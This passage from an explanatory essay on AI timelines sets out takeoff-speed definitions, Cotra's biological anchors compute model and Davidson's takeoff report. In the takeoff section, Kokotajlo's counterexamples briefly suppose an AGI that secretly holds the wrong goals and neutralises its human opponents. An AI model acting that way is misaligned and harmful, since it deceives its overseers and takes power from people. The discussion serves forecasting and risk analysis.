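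Christiano then described a modern equivalent of this history, in which US output doubles in 15 years, roughly its fastest ever, and doubles again in the next seven. Observers agree that a new kind of growth has begun only at the end of those seven years, when things have already become very strange. He would not find that surprising, and wondered whether he and Kokotajlo really disagreed.

Kokotajlo accepted that the case supported him less than he had thought. He also agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries was a better measure than GWP, since growth would probably accelerate there first. But he maintained that the point of no return had passed by the time the acceleration was obvious, in about 1700. It now looks as if growth in the leading countries gave some warning and growth in GWP gave very little. Kokotajlo advised against relying heavily on this precedent, partly because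 it is unclear what in colonial history would correspond to an AI with the wrong goals.

### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts, a research group, Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. The start and end of such a process are often unclear, so Christiano proposed a test based on world output. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

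Doubling in four years requires annual growth near the bottom of Cotra's range for TAI, while doubling in one year requires 100%. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the world therefore has a few years of roughly the growth in Cotra's definition before growth becomes far faster. AI Impacts checked this pattern against economic history and found a likely exception between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, when growth may have sped up without the slower doubling first.

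"Slow" is relative here. A simple model in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and assumes that AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumptions that human output grows at 3% a year and that human and AI output both equal 1 in year 4.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
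|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 | |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 1.05 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.30 | 24% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 53% |
| 5 | 1.03 | 3.00 | 4.03 | 102% |

Output more than doubles between years 0 and 4, before its first one-year doubling in year 5, so this is a slow takeoff. But growth passes through Cotra's range of 20 to 30% in a single year, and two years later the economy is doubling annually. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the economy would grow by only about two-thirds in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would be fast.

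Kokotajlo thought the speed of a takeoff mattered because of the conditions people would face just before the point of no return. He would call a takeoff slower to the extent that:

- smaller AI failures give warning of larger ones
- the important AI systems differ from one another
- many people are alarmed about the risk
- progress is spread over many projects
- the world is already changing in strange and rapid ways

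He offered two counterexamples to show that Christiano's test could be wrong about these conditions. In one, companies invent technologies that could raise growth but take several years to deploy. Everyone can see that AI is becoming profitable, there are plenty of warnings, and many developers compete. Then someone builds an AGI that secretly has the wrong goals, and it neutralises its opponents well before the earlier inventions reach most of the economy. Research speeds up so much that annual growth goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. The takeoff therefore counts as fast by the test, even though people have had years of warning.

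In the other, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and uses them to scale up existing designs, producing a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is poor at handling objects but good at science and at predicting what people will do, and it quickly neutralises its opposition. It is too expensive to transform the economy at once, and the restrictions its operators placed on it take time to overcome. World output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow even though people had little warning.

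Christiano's test has no deployment clause. Adding one would deal with the first counterexample, because the technologies that could raise growth existed for years before the AGI. It would not help with the second, where the AI is too expensive to use widely at a profit.

The choice of test also affects people's probabilities. Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the intuitive sense and about 85% in the sense of GWP doublings. Christiano put it at about 30%. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% until a catastrophe, with no period of fast growth. In that case, GWP might never go through either of the doublings that the test compares.

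### Transformation without faster growth

Kokotajlo worried that control might be lost before growth sped up, while the writer Magnus Vinding worried that AI could remake the world without growth ever speeding up. Commenting on Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Vinding imagined a world economy that grows by only 1% a year for another 150 years, reaching about 4.4 times its present size. By then AI might still have changed society's values, or locked some in permanently, just as more rapidly developed AI could. Cotra's report had presented the growth definition as the one that best captured what philanthropists care about, but Vinding thought it left out a large class of the futures that worry people.

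Whether the deployment clause helps depends on when the imagined deployment happens. If people adopt each improvement as it appears and growth stays at 1%, no system ever meets the threshold. But Cotra has also described TAI as a model that would transform the economy if someone dropped it into the world *today*. Software from the 2170s might well do that, even if each year's progress was modest. On that reading, Vinding's slow transformation could include TAI, although growth would never jump.

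Vinding also raised the problem of crediting software with growth that has several causes. In his example, growth rises tenfold while software's share of the economy stays about where it is now. The deployment clause doesn't solve this problem, because it specifies only how widely people use the software. One could ask instead whether growth would have stayed low without the new software. But growth might also have stayed low without cheap energy, in which case a forecast based on AI alone would give too early a date.

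Vinding found the original comparison with the Industrial Revolution no clearer. The world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, according to estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. It more than tripled between 1940 and 1965 alone. Since software was a major part of the later growth, perhaps existing software had already had as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. This is a good objection to the qualitative definition, but it is less effective against Cotra's numerical one, which requires a tenfold rise in the growth *rate*, however much the economy has already grown.

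Karnofsky agreed that the definition was "quite vague" and that one couldn't simply hand it to professional forecasters. He still thought it pointed at something important, and he hadn't seen a better way to do that. He also noted that a footnote in Cotra's report allows for AI that is transformative without making GDP behave as described. This largely answers Vinding's example of slow growth. But if AI can qualify without the growth, the growth rate illustrates the definition and no longer determines which systems meet it.

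Vinding was not satisfied, and asked why the term was suitable for estimating the year TAI would arrive, as Karnofsky had done, if it was too vague for forecasts that anyone could grade. A more exact milestone, such as AI that can replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs, would make grading easier. But a funder who wanted to know how much time was left to act would also have to forecast how many years separate that milestone from the point of no return.

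## Turning the definition into a compute target

AI has never made the world economy grow ten times faster, so Cotra had no past cases from which to predict a date. Instead, she estimated when a developer could afford the compute to train a *transformative model*, a single model that would cause this acceleration if people ran copies of it everywhere.

### The virtual worker

The benchmark in Cotra's model was a virtual worker as capable as a remote employee. She considered this enough for a transformation, though not strictly necessary. The benchmark is convenient because forecasters can start from existing estimates of how much computation a human brain performs.

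A model that met the growth definition in 2020 would have had to double the world economy by about 2024, and Cotra saw two broad ways it could do this. It might automate so many jobs that large parts of the economy could grow at a pace closer to the speed at which AI workers think. Or it might act as an automated scientist and speed up research by much more than ten times. It would then have to produce another technology within a couple of years, such as atomically precise manufacturing, that raised growth tenfold. Research would have to speed up more than growth because inventing the technology and deploying it must both fit into the same few years.

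Cotra judged that a virtual worker could do enough of this, but she did not calculate how much growth it would cause. Economists disagree about whether growth would come anywhere near 20 to 30% a year. If it would be lower, meeting the definition would require a more capable model or something besides a model.

### Affordability as a stand-in for arrival

In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others estimated the brain's computing power, extrapolated the falling price of computers, and predicted human-level AI for roughly when a computer as powerful as a brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra told Filan that these forecasts tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. She thought they had left out most of the cost. A computer powerful enough to run a mind still needs the right program, and in machine learning, finding that program requires a training run. In her 2020 report, she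 mainly tries to estimate how much that training run would cost.

Using affordability as the proxy assumes that compute is the scarcest ingredient. Epoch AI gives some reasons to believe this. Many of the methods behind deep learning were decades old before researchers had enough compute to make them competitive, and larger training runs have improved models predictably. Compute is also much easier to measure than the quality of data or ideas.

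The proxy could still give a date that is too late, because a set of specialised models might be enough, or a single model with uneven abilities might cost less than a balanced virtual worker. Cold Takes adds that AI too weak to automate science could still earn a lot of money or help researchers make compute cheaper, and that either would make the decisive training run happen sooner.

A forecast based on compute could also give too early a date. A developer that can afford the compute might lack suitable data or training environments. Training a model to do original research, for example, would require millions of attempts at research and a way to score them. Cold Takes says setting this up could be prohibitively difficult.

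A long training run could add a delay. Filan gave the example of a run of 10^30 FLOP on a machine that performs 10^20 FLOP a second, which would take 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years. Cotra replied that developers can do much of the work in parallel. Research on batch sizes suggested that a model learning from 100 million examples could often process 100,000 at a time, which leaves only 1,000 steps in sequence. She thought this would probably work for the cheaper training runs she considered, but was unsure about the most expensive ones.

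Strictly speaking, the model's output is the probability that enough compute will be affordable by a given year. Rose Hadshar describes it this way in a comparison of forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that much of Yudkowsky's criticism misunderstands how the report connects its compute estimates to an overall forecast. Cotra did treat affordable compute and the arrival of transformative AI as closely related, though. She thought the errors from using this proxy were considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty about how much compute a transformative model would need.

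### From a brain to a model

The calculation starts with an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, investigated how powerful a computer must be to run the brain's "software" at normal speed. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal roughly once a second. If each signal counts as one to ten FLOP, the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second.

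This leaves out computation inside the neurons. The brain has about a thousand synapses per neuron, so this computation would add much to the total only if each neuron did about a thousand times as much as a synapse. Carlsmith looked for such hidden computation and found most of the candidates implausible. Many people find the argument too simple for an organ as mysterious as the brain, and Cotra allowed for a couple of orders of magnitude of error.

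She then took one order of magnitude off the figure because a transformative model needs neither all of the brain's abilities nor quite its power. The definition matters here too, since a more demanding threshold would justify a smaller reduction. She also added two orders of magnitude because people usually design less efficient things than evolution does. An eye, for example, has a higher resolution than a camera, is smaller and needs far fewer calories to make. Although solar panels convert more sunlight into energy than leaves do, they are much more expensive to manufacture.

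The net result is 10^16 FLOP per *subjective second*, one order of magnitude more than the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, or about three or four words when reading. The unit lets one compare a model that reads a thousand times faster than a person with one that reads at human speed.

If the model's size depends only on the brain, somebody could have made the same calculation in 1960, and the answer doesn't reflect the improvement in algorithms since then. Cotra accepted that the approach was "kind of timeless". She tried to correct for this by comparing nature with 2020 technology, which is better than 1960 technology. She also made the range of possible model sizes wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would not change the results much.

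The next quantity is the number of *parameters*, the values that are adjusted during training. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would have about the same ratio of computation to parameters as existing neural networks. Those networks perform about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they turn an input into an output. To keep up with human speech and reactions, a model would have to do this 0.1 to 10 times a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second.

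A model that performs 10^16 FLOP per second would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra chose a ratio of about 30 FLOP per second per parameter, somewhat above the middle of the range of ratios on a logarithmic scale, because developers would try to keep the parameter count down to reduce the training data needed. This gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly one for each synapse in the brain and 1,800 times as many as GPT-3 had.

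### The training formula

Cotra's formula for the compute needed to train the model is:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

- *F* is the computation the model performs in one subjective second, about 10^16 FLOP.
- *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that make up one data point.
- *P* is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14.
- *K* and *α* describe how much data a model of a given size needs, so that *KP*^*α* is the number of data points.

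The formula multiplies the number of data points by the length of each and by the compute needed to run the model for a second. Cotra's central value for *α* was 0.8, based mainly on OpenAI's experiments with language models. At that value, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the data by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. With *K* set to 1,700, as in her worked example, a transformative model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. If each lasts one subjective second, training takes about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. Her published medians imply a figure closer to 10^30 because she combined whole probability distributions rather than single central values.

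Training compute rises more than proportionally with the required capability. Suppose a stricter definition requires a model that performs ten times as many FLOP per second. Under Cotra's assumptions, that model also has ten times as many parameters, and so needs 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as much data. Training compute therefore rises about 63-fold.

The worked example concerned a model that could master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra supposed that this would take 3 billion parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds:

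$$10^{11} \times 3600 \times 1700 \times (3 \times 10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, her optimistic figure for 2020, the training run would have cost about $200 million. She wasn't surprised that nobody had paid that much for a model good at learning games.

### Horizon length, where the definition matters most

The effective horizon length is how long a model must act before we can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately. A model that plays StarCraft may get feedback only when the game ends, and a student may work on a hard problem for an hour before learning whether the answer is right. For evolution, the equivalent is a large part of an animal's life, because natural selection depends on whether the animal reproduces.

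Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Under the formula, a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more compute. She divided the range into three parts, each spanning three orders of magnitude. The median training run takes about 10^31 FLOP with a short horizon, 3 × 10^34 with a medium one, and 10^38 with a long one.

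Her case for long horizons depends on the growth definition. A model that doubled the economy in four years would have to handle many jobs and research problems that its training had not covered, so it would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Standard training methods are far less efficient than that. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years, whereas professional players reach their level in a few years. GPT-3 trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, and it was much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language.

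Cotra thought researchers were unlikely to design by hand a learning method as good as people's. They would more likely have to use meta-learning, in which ordinary training finds a model that has its own, better way of learning. Evolution probably gave people and other animals the ability to learn in a similar way, by selection over many generations. If it takes months or years to see which of two animals learns better, it might take as long to compare two versions of a model.

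Cotra thought that weaker AI, trained with shorter horizons, could automate more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do, or make it much more efficient. A customer service model, for example, could learn English from the internet, then learn to predict what human agents said in recorded calls, then improve from customers' ratings. Each piece of feedback would cover a few minutes of conversation at most. Code-completion programs already worked in a similar way in 2020.

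Developers may also be able to train a transformative model on shorter horizons. A supervisor can reward behaviour that tends to have later benefits, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. Developers can train a model to take single steps of reasoning and have it combine them into long arguments. Some long-term skills may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's program for the strategy game Dota had a horizon of only about two minutes but still beat strong players, largely because it was so good at fast combat that it did not need to master the strategy of a whole game.

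In Cotra's simple model of such a mixture, a fraction *q* of the training data goes to skills that take one second, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2. The longer horizon requires about 150,000 times as much training compute, and in 2020 there was hardly any evidence about the right value of *q*.

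### The other anchors

Cotra called the brain-sized models with short, medium and long horizons the "neural network anchors". She combined them with three other anchors that use biology differently, and weighted each of the six by her probability that it was about right. The table lists them in order of increasing compute.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median training compute with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
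|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
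| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | | More than evolution | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds and got 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind had used for AlphaStar. She raised this a thousandfold, mainly because machine learning needs far more data than a child does and because evolution may have given babies knowledge that a model would have to learn.

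Even the higher figure seemed too low to her. If a transformative model cost so little, she would have expected some company to have trained one by 2020, or at least to have earned huge sums from something close to it. She ruled out any requirement below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27. This moved the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28. People who expected TAI within about five years told her she had too much faith in markets and was close to ruling out their view in advance. She agreed she was "sort of" doing that, though "not in an absolute sense".

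The growth definition supports her scepticism, because the lifetime anchor implies that a modest increase in spending might have taken world growth from 3% to 30% without any years of intermediate growth. If the threshold had been lower, such as AI that adds one percentage point to growth, it would have been much less strange for one large training run to be enough to reach it.

The genome anchor is based on the observation that evolution searched through genomes, which direct the growth of brains but are far smaller, rather than directly through all possible brains. The human genome contains about 750 million bytes, so Cotra assumed a model with about that many parameters that still performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She combined this with a horizon of 1 to 32 years.

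No one knew how to build a network with so few parameters for the amount of computation it does. The video game example gave her another reason to doubt the anchor. Mice and people have genomes of about the same size. If learning to learn took only one data point per byte of genome, a model that picked up new games quickly would have cost less than $3 million to train, not $200 million. Researchers had tried to build such models without success, which she considered substantial evidence against the anchor.

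The evolution anchor assumes that training would take as much computation as evolution did. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra guessed that about 10^21 ancestral animals were alive at a typical moment, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performed about 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP. She was about 90% confident that this would be enough, because developers can avoid some of evolution's waste. For example, populations in nature were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a very noisy test of intelligence. She also noted that training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution.

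The combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude of compute, so the weights matter a great deal. Cotra called choosing them the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and most of the criticism she received was about them. Equal weights produced a similar median date but quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years.

### From compute to a date

At the prices of 2021, Cold Takes estimates, training a model somewhat larger than a brain on tasks lasting days, weeks or months would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

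- **Hardware.** The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Over the rest of the century it would fall by about six orders of magnitude in total, half as many as in the previous 75 years.
- **Spending.** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. This would double about every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which Cotra expected around 2050.
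- **Algorithms.** Better methods would halve the compute that a transformative model requires every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on these trends. She considered algorithmic progress the least certain of them. Her rates came mainly from a couple of studies, one of which measured how much less compute was needed to match the image recognition of 2012. She told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" for the limits.

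Combining these trends gives a rough estimate for 2050. A dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and would buy about 4 × 10^20 after the price halves twelve times. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost around $800 billion by then, which would buy about 3 × 10^32 FLOP. If algorithms also double in efficiency every 2.5 years from 2025, they would be about 1,000 times as efficient after ten doublings. The training run would then be equivalent to about 3 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

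This is more than the median requirement for the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, which together have 65% of the weight. Cotra's probability for 2050 was lower, about 46%. Each anchor covers a wide range, so the true requirement could be well above its median, and she expected progress in hardware and algorithms to slow before 2050. She also assumed that if even as much computation as evolution used was not enough, there would be no TAI this century.

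*Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post on the report, gives the report's results as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cold Takes puts the 50% point at 2055. Cotra thought the calculation overestimated the probability for the near future, when missing data or regulation could hold developers back, and underestimated it for the distant future, when they would have had time to find cheaper methods. She expected these errors to roughly cancel near the median, and she rounded 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

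All these dates depend on what Cotra knew in 2020. Researchers have since corrected several of her inputs, especially the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The 2026 retrospective by Astral Codex Ten rejects her date but credits her with anticipating the AI boom.

### A growth forecast without a growth rate

The training formula does not include the tenfold acceleration as a number. The model's only economic growth rate is 3% a year, which Cotra assumed for the largest economy until 2100 to calculate how much a developer could spend. The model can forecast explosive growth without including any acceleration because it only has to describe the years before TAI. For those years, 3% is a reasonable assumption unless weaker AI accelerates growth first.

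Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition, and that the anchors affect the result much more than the exact wording about GWP. This is very likely true for small changes to the definition. If she had required 30% growth instead of 20%, she would have had no obvious reason to change any number in the formula, because nobody can say how much more capable a model must be to add ten percentage points of growth.

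But a large change to the definition would alter which horizons Cotra thought necessary. If TAI meant AI that could take over 5% of today's work, short horizons would be enough by her own argument, and the median requirement would be about 10^31 FLOP. With her actual definition, she had to take seriously the possibility that the model would need years of experience for every data point, which would put the median at 10^38 FLOP.

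## Measuring how far the date moves when the definition changes

The number of years between a requirement of 10^31 FLOP and one of 10^38 depends on how fast developers' effective compute grows.

### From orders of magnitude to years

Let *C*<sub>0</sub> be the effective compute of the largest training run today, and suppose that this quantity multiplies by *g* every year. After *t* years it is *C*<sub>0</sub>*g*^*t*. If a definition of TAI requires *R* FLOP, developers will reach it after

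$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(R/C_0)}{\log_{10} g}$$

years. Now suppose a stricter definition needs *k* more orders of magnitude, so that *R* becomes 10^*k* × *R*. Subtracting the first date from the second gives the delay:

$$\Delta t = \frac{k}{\log_{10} g}$$

*R* and *C*<sub>0</sub> cancel out, so two people who disagree widely about how much compute TAI needs can still agree on how far a change of definition would move the date, as long as they agree on *k* and *g*.

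The table shows this for three growth rates. According to Scott Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, forecasters following Cotra's approach assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. The third rate, a factor of 50, is the product of Epoch AI's more recent growth estimates for training compute and algorithms.

| Change in the definition | Extra orders of magnitude (*k*) | Delay at 3.6× a year | Delay at 10.7× | Delay at 50× |
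|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs ten times the training compute | 1 | 1.8 years | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Needs a model that performs ten times as many FLOP per second (Cotra's formula) | 1.8 | 3.2 years | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| All cognitive tasks instead of a fifth of them (Tom Davidson's estimate) | 4 | 7.2 years | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Long training horizon instead of a short one (Cotra's medians) | 7 | 12.6 years | 6.8 | 4.1 |

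So the definition matters less when AI progresses faster. At a rate of 50 times a year, even the largest change of definition in the table moves the date by about four years.

*k* is hard to find. Nobody has trained a transformative model, let alone two that meet different definitions, so one can't just compare their costs.

### Davidson's gap between a fifth of tasks and all of them

The most careful estimate of such a gap comes from Tom Davidson, who published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023 while at Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know both when AGI would arrive and how long the world would have AI that was already very useful but couldn't yet do everything.

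His *Takeoff speeds report* defines AGI as an AI system, or a collection of them, that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks. He weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020, so "20% of tasks" means the tasks that accounted for 20% of that year's pay for cognitive work. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made this a priority. This condition resembles Cotra's deployment clause but has the advantage of a time limit.

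Davidson's best guess was that AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective training compute as AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, but the evidence for this figure conflicts.

Comparing species suggests a smaller gap. Chimpanzees probably couldn't do a fifth of human work even if evolution had optimised them for it, and human brains have only about three times as many synapses as theirs. Training a model with three times as many parameters on three times as much data takes roughly ten times the compute. On this evidence, *k* could be as low as 1.

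Evidence from language models suggests a larger *k*. Davidson expected them to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training compute than others, and jobs vary more than benchmarks do. Computers have also long automated work without coming close to general ability. If *k* is between 1 and somewhat above 4, the delay at a growth rate of 10.7 times a year could range from one year to more than four.

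Davidson expected the step from 20% to 100% to take less time than the 7.2 years the formula gives at 3.6 times a year. His median was about three years, assuming AGI arrives by 2100, with a 25% chance of less than one year and a 20% chance of more than ten. His estimate was shorter because he expected AI to speed up AI research before it could do everything. When AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy, he expected that speedup to be a factor of between 1.3 and 1.8, and investors to be spending heavily. His simulations suggested that automation shortens the gap by a factor of about 2.5. That would reduce 7.2 years to 2.9, close to his median, although his model calculates the growth of each input separately and doesn't start from a fixed 3.6.

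### How the same date responds to wrong inputs

An error in *g* works differently from a change in the definition, because it affects the whole distance to TAI. If *D* is the number of orders of magnitude still to cover, and a forecaster assumes growth of *g*<sub>1</sub> when the true figure is *g*<sub>2</sub>, the date will be wrong by

$$D\left(\frac{1}{\log_{10} g_1}-\frac{1}{\log_{10} g_2}\right)$$

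years. Davidson's median requirement for AGI was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and GPT-3 had used about 10^23, so *D* was about 13. Covering that distance at 3.6 times a year takes 23 years from 2020, which gives 2043. At 10.7 times a year it takes under 13, which gives about 2033. The definition of AGI is the same in both calculations.

Changing the definition while keeping growth at 3.6 would move the date that far only if the new definition made the requirement about a million times smaller. That reduction is a hundred times larger than the gap between AI that can do all cognitive tasks and AI that can do a fifth of them.

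Davidson's full model gives similar results. According to Astral Codex Ten, the median date moved from 2053 in Cotra's model to 2043 in Davidson's. In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of what AI companies would do next. With those numbers, the model gives AGI in 2030. This 13-year shift is somewhat larger than the formula's 11 years, as expected, because faster progress in Davidson's model also brings forward the automation of research.

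Alexander attributes most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7. They also made the smaller mistake of leaving out the lengthening of training runs. Their estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, and with these they anticipated the boom in data centres.

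The definition contributed to this mistake. Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the newest one needed about 44 times less compute to match the performance of AlexNet, the breakthrough model of 2012. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate, partly because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not measure their progress on a transformative task. She also thought such a task might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

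This guess was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where researchers have more left to improve. But the adjustment explains less than a third of Cotra's error on algorithms, and her estimate would still have been much too low if she had simply used 68%.

A formal test might have caught the problem earlier. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for using fixed values instead of distributions for the rates of progress in algorithms and hardware. Cotra let readers change the algorithmic rate, but her published probabilities reflect her uncertainty about the compute requirement far more than her uncertainty about growth. Under those probabilities, there was less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the median as of early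 2026.

Alexander also argues that the choice of biological anchor hardly mattered, because the higher and lower anchors cancel out. He says that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. That is a fair point about the average, but a definition can favour one anchor over the rest. Going from Cotra's short horizon to her long one adds 12.6 years at her rate of growth, slightly more than the 11 years from getting the growth rate wrong. Definitions that far apart would need separate forecasts.

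### Test-time compute and what counts as scaling

Some of Alexander's critics think he gives too much credit to the trend in training compute. Since 2024, developers have also improved their models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which uses more *test-time compute*. One critic estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, much of the improvement came from scaling test-time compute, which Cotra's model did not track. Yudkowsky had warned that a new method might make her calculation obsolete, and the critic considers longer reasoning an example.

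Alexander sees it as a bend in one trend, too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude. Others who defend Cotra accept that it brought perhaps two years of progress at almost no cost. But they doubt that developers can repeat the gain, because running a model that reasons for long enough costs more than hiring a person.

In the formula, a one-off gain of two years' progress at 10.7 times a year reduces *D* by about two orders of magnitude and leaves *g* unchanged. That is useful but much smaller than the effect of the algorithmic error, so Alexander is probably right about the arithmetic. The cost of test-time compute matters more for definitions. Test-time compute can move the date of AGI without moving the date of TAI in Cotra's sense, because a model that matches an expert only by reasoning for hours, at ten times the expert's wage, could count as AGI and still fail her deployment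 clause.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes constant growth. When growth varies, one has to add it up year by year until it reaches *k* orders of magnitude:

$$\int_{t}^{t+\Delta t}\log_{10} g(s)\,ds = k$$

After about 2050, Cotra's model has spending on training grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. If the price of compute and the amount of compute that algorithms require both kept halving every two and a half years, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year. It would take 3.9 years to grow by one order of magnitude and 16 years to cross Davidson's gap. Any slowdown in hardware and algorithmic progress would make crossing the gap take even longer.

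The definition therefore matters most to people who think TAI is far off. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 but the tenfold acceleration in 2050 expects a gap of 20 years. If training compute grew 10.7 times a year, it would increase by more than 20 orders of magnitude over that gap, nearly as many as Cotra's entire range of estimates covers. At 1.8 times a year, it would increase by about five. So anyone who expects both dates has to expect either a sharp slowdown in compute growth or some obstacle that extra training compute does not remove.

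Physical equipment could be such an obstacle. In the growth model that Davidson used, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold until the world builds more physical capital or develops better technology. Training a better model doesn't by itself add physical capital, so no finite *k* will satisfy a definition that requires more output than this.

Running the AI takes compute too. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes AI that can perform a task from AI that could fully automate it. Full automation also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson estimated that matching one human brain would take about ten A100 chips. At that rate, replacing 100 million people at once would take a billion chips. Better chips and more efficient models reduce the number, but the date still depends on how many chips exist as well as on the size of the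 largest training run.

If the definition requires actual effects, the forecast also has to include the deployment lag. Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but that businesses would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in over 95%, even if the AI was safe. Faster growth in compute would shorten the first period much more reliably than the second.

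Early automation has the opposite effect to a slowdown, because each order of magnitude takes less time than the last when AI speeds up AI research. Making a definition stricter therefore moves the date less than making it looser by the same amount. Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year between the 20% and 100% milestones, and might grow a hundredfold a year. His four orders of magnitude would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth.

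### One model, several milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has a model in which automation speeds up research in this way. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses one simulation to date a series of capabilities, so it shows what happens when the definition changes and everything else stays the same. Four of its milestones are, in order:

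- **Automated Coder (AC).** The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could do all white-collar work.
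- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI).** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

None of these mentions economic growth. TED-AI is the milestone that Cotra now uses for her own forecast.

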